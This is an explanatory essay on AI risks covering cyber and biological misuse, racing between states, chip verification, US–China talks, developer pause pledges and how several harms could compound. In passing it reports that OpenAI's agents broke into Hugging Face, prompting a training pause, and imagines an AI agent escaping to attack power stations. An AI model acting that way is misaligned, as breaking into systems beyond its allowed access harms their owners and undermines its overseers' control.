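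In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start, because little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of critical flaws in popular software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

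Lambert reasonably points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaws, for instance, a criminal still has to get victims to visit a particular website. The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous, since people can start to fix a flaw once it is public. But a couple of quiet months after GLM-5.3's release were not strong evidence of safety, because criminals take time to adopt new tools and victims may not discover a break-in until much later.

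Barak offers a more general reason for optimism. If more computing power means more intelligence, and well-meaning people have far more computing power than attackers, they should usually be able to stay ahead. But this overall advantage doesn't help a particular victim. An attacker can spend $168 attacking one clinic, which may have almost none of the world's defensive computing power. Barak recognises this problem and wants governments and AI companies to help smaller organisations in particular.

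The dispute is partly about timing. Defenders have better long-term prospects in cyberspace because they can fix a flaw once for everyone and can often use the best models first. But over the next few years, attackers can target organisations that are slow to install the fixes. Frequent, costly attacks therefore seem more likely than a permanent collapse of digital security, although a single attack on payments or electricity could still be severe.

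### Why biology is less certain

Barak is less sure whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage in biology. Attackers there face physical obstacles that hackers don't, but lack of knowledge may be a bigger barrier to biological weapons than to other mass-casualty weapons, because many people could get the materials and equipment. Defenders face physical obstacles too, since they can't immunize a billion people overnight the way a software company can send a fix to a billion devices.

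International health organisations aim to develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections doubled every week, one case would become about 20,000 in that time, and manufacturers would still have to produce and distribute the vaccine. Governments could slow the spread with measures such as stay-at-home orders, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but these would severely disrupt daily life and the economy.

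Work on better defences can start before an attack. Barak recommends systems that detect new viruses early, better protective equipment, faster vaccine development and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. Developers can also train models to refuse dangerous questions about biology. Barak sees these refusals as a way to gain time, because he expects open-weight models to make the information available eventually.

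## Why weak international governance makes the other risks harder to contain

A developer can train its models to refuse questions about pathogens, but an attacker can then use a model from a country where developers don't. Many protections against AI likewise work well only if other countries adopt them, and each country may gain by not adopting them. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe at 16.6% for racing and about 14% for governance failure. A simple game shows why governments that fear the same disaster might still fail to prevent it.

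### Why both sides race

Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. The scores are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing earns A one more point in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. Neither has misunderstood the danger, and replacing one leader with a wiser one wouldn't change the scores.

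A reliable, large enough penalty for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other country does. Suppose any country that races loses 1.5 points through sanctions or lost access to chips. Racing alone would then bring 2.5 points, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing against another racer would bring 0.5, less than the 1 from restraint. A penalty of half a point would be too small, because the gain from racing is a full point.

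The penalty also has to be larger if violations are hard to detect. If inspectors catch half of racers, the penalty has to exceed 2 points; if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. False accusations raise the required penalty further. If inspectors catch half of racers but also wrongly accuse a quarter of the countries that restrain themselves, restraint lowers the chance of punishment by only 25 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 4 points.

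These conclusions depend on the scores. If leaders came to believe that racing alone was also dangerous for the country that raced, and scored it only 2.5, each country would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. They would then need reassurance more than punishment. Sharing evidence about accidents in talks could help provide that reassurance, even if nobody can enforce anything.

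International negotiations on AI also leave out most of the world. Saeri and colleagues' panel thought that AI developers and governments were most responsible for addressing the risks, while users and the general public were most vulnerable to them. A country with no leading developer could be harmed by an AI race without having a say in it.

### What inspectors could verify

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because very few factories can make them. A register could record each chip's movement from the factory to a data centre. But buyers can smuggle chips, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a US investigation into one suspected case. A company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without the chips entering its country.

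Large data centres are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines, cooling equipment and buildings that satellites can photograph. If each chip and its cooling used 2 kilowatts, a site drawing 100 megawatts could run about 50,000 chips. Inspectors could compare that estimate with what the owner had declared. They would have more trouble with many small sites, or with a cluster inside a factory that already used a lot of electricity.

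Neither method shows what the chips are doing, and the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and developers would have to show inspectors a training history that matched the records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 5% of its declared chips for secret training, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used for that training.

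Random checks can't find chips that nobody declared. Better methods also make small hidden sites more useful each year. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds annually, 1,000 hidden chips could do three years from now what takes 27,000 today. Any limit based on computing power would have to fall just as quickly. Once a model is trained, someone can copy it onto a few drives and carry them across a border.

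Inspectors could therefore probably detect a large, fast project much better than a small, slow one. That would still be useful over the next few years, since the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing power. Getting access to the data centres may be a bigger obstacle, because a government that also uses them for military work has an obvious reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

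### What the gaps do to the other risks

Attackers can look for the country with the weakest rules. Suppose 95 of the world's 100 suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers' orders. An attacker who knows this will order from one of the other five, so 95% compliance may provide far less than 95% protection. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 are even harder to contain, because downloads cross borders without inspection. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also warn that rivalry between governments could increase the pressure to invest in lethal autonomous weapons, while drawing money and attention away from other dangers.

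Companies can move profits between countries almost as easily as software. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion in profit in a country with a 25% tax on profits but reports it in a country that charges 10%. The company saves $1.5 billion, and the first country loses $2.5 billion that it could have spent on workers who had lost their jobs. A worldwide minimum rate of 15% would cut the saving to $1 billion, so the company would have less reason to move the profit but would still gain from doing so.

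Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a minimum tax that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, planned for this reason. But in January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the tax's main provisions. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, so a government that wants to redistribute the gains from AI may have trouble taxing the firms that receive them.

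Fear of a rival also gives leaders a reason to centralise power. A government that believes it is in a race can argue that public hearings would reveal secrets, or that several competing developers would waste scarce chips. The argument may sometimes be correct, but citizens can't check it if the evidence is classified. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which observed that people often justify the urgency of beating China by assuming that American AI would have better values. That assumption makes almost any concentration of power at home seem better than letting China win.

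KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump said in November he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that tried. Such a policy would give the US government more control over the computing power that other countries depend on.

### What the United States and China have agreed

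The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

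An incident channel between two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent developed in one country escaped and attacked power stations in the other, a quick call might persuade the victim that nobody had ordered the attack. But each government would decide for itself what to report, and a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". The statements are compatible if he wants a deal with China but no wider body. KJZZ notes that he gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing.

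Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. In his published remarks, Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

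TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves 500 targets an hour, for example, has about seven seconds for each one, so the officer's involvement is mostly a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people.

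The United States alone imposed the strictest rule between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the summit, it restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

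One day before the announcement, Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Evidently, these protections can have gaps even in a country that joined the declaration.

Chip controls may slow a competitor, but a country can't avoid them by showing restraint, as it can with the penalty in the game. China can't get the best American chips by promising to develop AI more carefully, so the controls give it little reason to be careful and a strong reason to build its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they can still buy because they are trying to build their own.

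The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese scholar Zhu Feng says he doesn't expect such summits to change relations substantively. He may well be right about the rivalry, but a working incident channel would be worth having even if it didn't change.

### What binds and what is only promised

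Outside these talks, the arrangements range from enforceable law to company policy:

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding on companies that offer models in the EU | European Commission | Fines or removal from the market |
| US chip export rules | Binding on exporters | US government | Legal penalties |
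| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in writing | The two governments | No stated penalty |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Described by officials | No named body | No stated penalty |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Advisory | No inspectors | No penalty |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies | No legal penalty |
| Developers' pause pledges | Company policy | Mostly the company | The company can change the pledge |

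The EU has the strongest rules aimed at AI models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. If breaking a rule earned the company €1 billion and the chance of getting caught were 50%, the expected fine would be €750 million, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. The power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent. But the Act exempts purely military uses, and it can't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model that Europeans then download from elsewhere.

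The United Nations includes nearly every country but has much less power. In 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can help governments agree on the facts that a wider agreement would depend on, but it can't inspect data centres or punish governments.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December, officials and companies set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its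 controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date.

These dates make the accord easier to judge, since anyone can ask in February whether a company has an auditor, but the quality of the audits will be harder to assess. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and they plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). No Chinese developer signed, so even full compliance would leave the international race largely unchanged.

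### Developers that offer to slow down

Developers face a version of the same game, but they compete for customers and investors instead of territory and security. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the old promise, Anthropic could have received the lowest score in the table by holding back while others raced. The new policy avoids that outcome, but it also means that two evenly matched developers would both keep going when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

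In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators could make later agreements easier to verify, but they can't slow development unless a company, or someone with authority over it, acts on their findings.

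Companies can pause for a while without an agreement when the danger involves their own systems. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company announced a broader pause in September, according to the Associated Press. By December, however, AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These pauses show that a leading developer can accept a delay of some weeks, but they don't show that it would give up its lead.

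Competition law is another obstacle to coordination, because rivals that agree to produce less can look like a cartel. A government could approve an agreement or set the pace itself. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A national ban would solve the coordination problem between American companies, but it would solve it between countries only if the others followed. Pausing may also have side effects.

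### Whether national law or deterrence could be enough

There is a good case that countries don't need a world regulator for most AI harms. A national court can compensate someone injured by a faulty system, and a government can pass a law faster than 190 countries can negotiate a treaty. Different countries can also try different rules and copy what works. Large markets have influence beyond their borders, since any developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules.

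Smaller countries have some influence too. In 2021, Australia planned to make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distributed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount that Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, but the companies had shown that they could make regulation harder for a country that relied on their services.

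Liability is less effective for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion considers releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most $500 million, a twentieth of that. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, although insurers would struggle to cover a loss of that size. A court can also do little about a foreign developer with no property in the court's country.

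Deterrence might restrain governments where courts can't. Suppose the two countries play the game every year, and each will race permanently once it sees the other race. A country that breaks the truce gains one point in the first year (4 instead of 3), then loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3). If the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing each year, the expected losses are at least as large as the gain, and restraint can hold without a treaty.

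But this also requires the countries to detect each other's cheating. If cheating went unnoticed for three years, the chance of the game continuing would have to be at least about 79% a year for the truce to hold. The argument fails if the cheater could gain a lead so large that the other country could never retaliate. Belief in a coming intelligence explosion, even if it is false, therefore makes this kind of truce fragile.

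In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres, and that this fear could deter every state from trying. Deterrence might work between governments that can see one another's projects clearly, but often they can't. A rival could mistake a civilian data centre for a bid for dominance, or notice a real bid too late. Deterrence avoids the years of negotiation a treaty would take, but it depends much more on intelligence agencies judging rivals' projects correctly.

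### The danger of a strong international body

A body that could enforce a worldwide limit on AI would be extremely powerful, because it would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and be able to cut off a violator's supply. A state or company that gained control of it could halt its rivals' projects while continuing its own, and the body's inspectors could pass on the secrets they saw. People who worry about a small group escaping all checks have good reason to worry about this too, particularly because no outside power would be left to resist.

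The usual safeguard is to separate inspection from punishment. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Separating the two roles makes the agency hard to use as a weapon, but the veto protects violators with powerful allies. If inspectors caught 80% of racers and a veto blocked punishment in 60% of those cases, a racer would face only a 32% chance of punishment, and the penalty in the game would have to exceed about 3 points instead of 1. The United States and China both have vetoes, so they could always block sanctions against themselves.

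The objection is therefore much stronger against a body that can license or stop AI development than against one that can only inspect and publish its findings. An inspectorate would leave punishment to governments, several of which already have the means, such as control over the supply of chips. Governments could also set its mandate to expire after five years unless renewed. It might still be biased, and some states would ignore it. But it would give a country deciding whether to restrain its own AI development better evidence about its rival than the rival's promises.

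## Why several harms at once could be worse than their sum

A country could face mass layoffs, a wave of cyberattacks and a government that ignores its courts, all within a few years. Bales argues that these harms could do far more damage together than separately, mainly because each can weaken the institutions that have to deal with the others. If he is right, anyone who studies the four risks one at a time will underestimate how badly the next decade could go.

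### The three claims

Bales uses the word "polycrisis" for several crises that worsen one another. His argument consists of three claims:

- Harms: AI will cause several kinds of harm that it makes sense to treat separately.
- Interaction: together, these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- Catastrophe: the combined damage will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

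The claim about harms is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power, and only some of these need to happen for the claim to hold. He recognises that anyone could lengthen the list by counting disinformation on two different days as two harms, so he requires the categories to be natural and useful.

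The claim about catastrophe is much harder to establish because it uses Ord's definition of catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Several harms could make one another worse, kill 2 million people and still fall short of that. The claim about interaction matters more for the next five to ten years, since it can be true of harms far too small to end civilisation.

Bales also makes three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that many governments and companies will continue to share power, so nobody can defy the rest of the world. The second is that change will be slow enough for people to follow, at least with help from AI tools. The third is that no AI agent will have an unlimited goal, like that of the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make ever more paperclips.

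Bales doesn't argue for these assumptions. They set aside the most dramatic AI scenarios, so his argument is relevant even to people who find those scenarios far-fetched. But the assumptions describe only the starting point, and in his argument the harms can still lead to a world in which one group dominates.

Bales wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA engineers study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. He therefore leaves out most of the good that AI might do, such as improving cyber defence. We can use his argument to identify ways for harms to combine, but not to estimate how likely they are to do so.

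### Four ways to weaken a response

One harm could make another worse. Hackers could steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon, for example, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. Bales mentions both cases but relies on a more general mechanism. Some harms reduce response capacity, which is a society's ability to notice a problem, agree on it and act in time. This makes every other harm harder to deal with, including harms unrelated to AI, such as a natural pandemic.

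**A broken social contract.** Historical work by Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson suggests that inequality and blocked careers can lead to years of unrest. A government dealing with riots and coup attempts collects less tax and enforces fewer rules. It might still have a good law on laboratory safety but no inspectors to enforce it. This process is usually slow, so it may only be starting by the end of a five-year window.

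**Institutions that are dealing with one emergency have less capacity to deal with another.** Bales gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain, which took up much of the time of government, doctors and scientists. At its peaks, hospitals had little room for other patients. The WannaCry cyberattack, which hit Britain's National Health Service in 2017, cost £92 million. The same attack would have done much more harm in a week when every intensive care bed was full.

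Repeated disasters can also exhaust people until they stop believing that a response will work. Of the four mechanisms, exhaustion has the most direct recent evidence, although it comes from an emergency that AI didn't cause. Some attacks directly damage the capacity to respond, as when drones disrupt shipping or terrorism makes groups within a country suspicious of one another.

**Insulated elites.** Rich people can protect themselves from many harms. If an AI failure shuts a public hospital, they can go to a private one, and street violence matters less to someone in a gated community. They may then be slow to notice the damage and have little reason to repair it, even though they have much of the power to do so. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that such insulation helped cause past societies to collapse.

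Money protects people from some harms much better than others. Living behind a gate doesn't protect anyone from a virus, and an attack on the payment system would freeze billionaires' accounts along with everyone else's. The protection that wealth gives elites would therefore explain neglect of unemployment better than neglect of pandemics.

**Poor public knowledge.** Disinformation can make people believe false claims and distrust true ones. If society is changing very quickly at the same time, even careful people will struggle to keep up, and groups that trust different sources may never agree that a problem exists. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that quarantines, masks and vaccines depend on public trust, which false stories about COVID-19 undermined. However, when Bales finished his paper in early 2025, he thought disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election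 results.

### A worked example

Suppose four harms would each do 10 units of damage if nobody responded. If they come one at a time, the response to each removes 60% of the damage, leaving 4 units per harm and 16 in total. If they all come at once, the response is weaker and removes only 20%, leaving 8 units per harm and 32 in total.

| Situation | Damage with no response | Share removed | Damage left |
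|---|---|---|---|
| Each harm comes alone | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| All four come together | 40 | 20% | 32 |
| All four come together and enlarge one another | 52 | 20% | 41.6 |

None of the harms is larger in the second row than in the first, but the damage doubles, entirely because the response is weaker.

Exhaustion alone could produce these figures. A country's institutions might know how to remove 60% of any harm but be able to remove only 8 units a year in total. If one 10-unit harm arrives each year for four years, they need to remove 6 units a year, which they can do, and 16 units remain at the end. If all four arrive in the same year, they need to remove 24 units but can remove only 8, or 20% of the total, so 32 remain. Two harms a year for two years would leave 24. The remaining harm therefore depends on both timing and spare capacity. A country able to remove 24 units in one year would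 be no worse off if the harms coincided.

A weaker response can't push the damage above 40 units, the total with no response at all. The total can go higher only if the harms enlarge one another. In the last row of the table, each harm makes each of the other three 10% larger, so every harm grows from 10 units to 13.

Interaction can also turn several serious harms into a catastrophe as the Delphi study defines it. If each unit of damage is $4 billion, the harms do $64 billion of damage when they happen separately and $128 billion when they happen together. Only the second total passes the study's $100 billion threshold. Apart from that threshold, these numbers are invented and are not an estimate of how much AI harms would actually interact.

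### How the four risks affect one another

Four risks form six pairs. Each risk in a pair can affect the other, which gives twelve possible effects:

| Cause | Affected risk | Direction | How it could work | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Power concentration | Worse | Wealth buys influence, and unrest leads to coup attempts | Historical accounts |
| Power concentration | Inequality | Worse | Those in control block taxes and competition law | Reasoning |
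| Inequality | Weak governance | Worse | Countries that gain little from AI have little reason to accept its rules | Reasoning |
| Weak governance | Inequality | Worse | Companies move profits to low-tax countries | Evidence of tax avoidance |
| Inequality | Weapons | Probably worse | More people have a grievance | Reasoning |
| Weapons | Inequality | Probably worse | Attacks hurt people who can't afford protection | Reasoning |
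| Power concentration | Weak governance | Either way | Rulers can break promises unseen, or make deals faster | Reasoning |
| Weak governance | Power concentration | Worse | Fear of a rival excuses secrecy and central control | Reasoning |
| Power concentration | Weapons | Either way | A dominant group arms itself freely, or keeps weapons from others | Reasoning |
| Weapons | Power concentration | Worse | Attacks justify emergency powers | Historical precedent |
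| Weak governance | Weapons | Worse | Dangerous models cross borders, and rivals pay for new weapons | Evidence that models spread |
| Weapons | Weak governance | Either way | Attacks cause mistrust, or shared fear leads to treaties | Historical precedent for treaties |

"Evidence" here means that people have observed the link in some form, even if no one has measured how much AI strengthens it. For instance, companies clearly move profits to avoid tax, but it is still an inference that AI will make this problem much larger.

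Power and inequality form the clearest loop, since wealth buys influence and influence protects wealth. Suppose each unit of extra inequality adds half a unit of power concentration, and each unit of power concentration adds 0.8 units of inequality. Each unit of extra inequality then leads to another 0.4 units, so an initial rise of 10 units would level off at about 17. If each unit led to another 0.9, the rise would reach 100, and if each led to 1 or more, inequality would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

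Bales makes the same point without numbers, warning that feedback loops are most worrying when their effect fades slowly or not at all. In his example, disinformation makes society function badly, which leads to unemployment and alienation, and these make people more likely to believe disinformation. Many loops fade quickly, so finding one is not enough to predict a disaster.

Weapons can concentrate power without anyone planning it. The Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government that faced frequent AI-assisted attacks could make a strong case for monitoring everyone's messages, and might keep those powers after the danger passed. Steven Feldstein, whose research Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite, found that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance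 programmes.

The link from weak governance to weapons is also fairly well supported. Open-weight models already carry advanced cyber abilities across borders. For biology, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's point that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's. A budget that small leaves few people to check whether states comply, though it doesn't prove that a better-funded body would stop an attack.

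The case for a combined effect is weakest for inequality and weapons. Very few people with grievances want to commit mass murder, so even a large rise in discontent might produce only a handful of extra attackers. But a single skilled attacker could kill many people, so the effect is hard to dismiss, though almost impossible to estimate.

Chin contrasts weapons with this kind of compounding. He classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as linear and first-order, meaning that a malicious person uses a capable model and the harm follows directly. Political instability after mass unemployment is second-order because it arises from people's response to an earlier harm. His description fits the attack very well but the aftermath less well, because the number of people a released virus kills depends on whether hospitals have room and whether the public believes the health ministry.

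### An earlier map of the connections

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew many of these connections in a 2022 diagram, three years before Bales. Arrows lead from current and near-term AI to the things it changes: relations between states, between states and companies, and between states and citizens, along with cybersecurity and social media. Further arrows lead to six sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and a repressive regime that never ends.

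Some arrows pass through a central box of general risk factors, which make every kind of catastrophe harder to prevent. For example, an AI race between two states could take money and attention away from preparing for pandemics. Social media algorithms could also polarise voters more, so that their representatives refuse to compromise and urgent laws don't pass. These two paths closely resemble what Bales says about exhausted institutions and poor public knowledge. He also includes the social contract and the insulation of elites, and puts more emphasis on loops.

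Each colour of arrow represents a different kind of link:

- a race to develop AI
- a war between great powers
- malicious use of AI
- carbon emissions from training models
- surveillance
- corporate lobbying and regulation
- changes in how the public behaves

Tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk, while relations between states and citizens affect only one, through surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that tension between states deserves more research, but they call any such comparison speculative because the arrows in their diagram don't show how large each effect is.

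The caution is necessary because surveillance could be a bigger problem than tension despite having a single arrow, for example if surveillance added 10 percentage points to one risk and tension added 1 point to each of five. The diagram also doesn't show economic inequality separately, so it can't be used to compare inequality's importance with that of the other three risks.

The diagram includes cybersecurity only as a cause of tension between states, because the diagram concerns existential risk and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged cybersecurity's other effects too small. That scope would be too narrow for a catastrophe of the size used in the Delphi study, since criminals could use an open-weight model to shut down hospitals or payment systems without any government taking part.

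### Small disruptions and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could end in an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" kind is a sudden event, usually the work of an AI far more capable than humans. The "accumulative" kind has four stages:

1. AI causes a series of smaller disruptions in areas such as the economy, politics and security.
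2. The disruptions interact, and society's resilience falls.
3. Resilience drops below a critical threshold.
4. A further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, triggers a collapse that nobody can reverse.

She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems trivial but the total can do lasting damage. Her graph of the process zigzags because recovery is possible between disruptions, but the trend still gets worse if each recovery is smaller than the loss before it.

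Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to show how these disruptions spread. One trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can overload the next. She argues that economic, political and military systems are connected in a similar way. For instance, if AI replaced many workers and the gains went to a few owners, the economic change could spread into politics.

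Kasirzadeh and Bales both expect ordinary harms to combine, and Bales describes their work as complementary. He explains in more detail how inequality or disinformation would weaken a society, while she relies on general features of connected systems and illustrates them with an imagined world of 2040. But Bales's account doesn't require a threshold or a trigger. The damage could grow steadily, and it could end in an orderly, functioning dictatorship rather than the collapse described in her accumulative hypothesis.

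The difference affects what people should look for. If Bales is right, governments should become visibly worse at their jobs as the harms build up. If there is a threshold, a country could appear to be coping until the trigger arrives, and people might then blame the trigger for a collapse that had been building for years.

Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 3 points a year net of partial recoveries, and collapses if a large shock hits when it has fewer than 50. It would survive the shock after ten years, when it has 70 points, but not after 17, when it has 49. If it lost 6 points a year, it would fall below 50 in the ninth year. The near-term outcome would therefore depend on the starting level, the rate of decline and the threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of critical thresholds to other research and lists the early warning signs of a threshold as an open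 question.

She considers the objection that an accumulative model is too complicated to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is realistic and can guide monitoring and computer simulations. That is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't yet make the hypothesis testable. Until someone says where a threshold lies, several calm years are consistent with both a slow approach to it and the absence of any threshold.

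Another objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become a global one. But connections also help people recover by letting countries share vaccines, food and expertise, and the pandemic disrupted the whole world without causing an unrecoverable collapse. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophes that are not existential, which is much easier to defend for the next ten years.

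### When one harm limits another

A disaster can make people safer from the next one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. AI incidents can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, as when OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

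In the worked example, suppose the first harm arrives alone and frightens the government into preparing properly. Its response removes 60% of the first harm and 80% of each of the other three. That leaves a total of 10 units (4 + 2 + 2 + 2), less than the 16 that remain when the harms don't affect one another. Interaction between harms can therefore make the total smaller than their sum as well as larger.

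Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms. He leaves such cases aside because he is studying futures in which things go badly wrong, where he expects damaging interactions to dominate. That is a reasonable way to study how a disaster could happen, but it selects cases in which harms compound, so it gives no reason to think that harms compound more often than people learn from them.

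He also grants that AI could increase governments' capacity. Officials could use it to process benefit claims faster or detect an outbreak sooner, and Barak hopes that courts and legislatures will use it to check the executive. In the exhaustion example, AI would have to triple the harm institutions can remove in a year, from 8 units to 24, before the harms could coincide without extra damage. AI may be able to triple how much paperwork institutions can process, but it is much less likely to triple the number of hospital beds.

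A more capable government isn't always a better one. Bales notes that a weak state could fall to an authoritarian coup and then become very strong. The new rulers could act quickly, but they might not learn what is wrong, because officials who fear punishment may hide bad news and citizens might have no way to report problems. Such a state would have only part of the response capacity that a society needs.

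### Counting each loss once

Claims that several harms together are worse than their sum are easy to get wrong, because an analyst can count the same loss under two harms. Bales warns against this but doesn't work out how to avoid it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the average total loss always equals the sum of the average losses from each harm, provided that nobody counts a loss twice and the figure for each harm includes the effects of its interaction with the others. In the worked example, each harm leaves 8 units when all four coincide, for a total of 32. This is more than the sum only if the sum uses the 4 units that each harm would leave alone, which add up to 16.

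Expert estimates of a single risk may already include its interactions with other harms. A panellist in the Delphi study who gave power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophe may have been imagining mass unemployment and a race with China as well. Raising that figure to allow for interaction would then count the interaction twice. If the panellist had imagined everything else staying normal, the figure would need adjusting. The published averages don't separate the two kinds of estimate.

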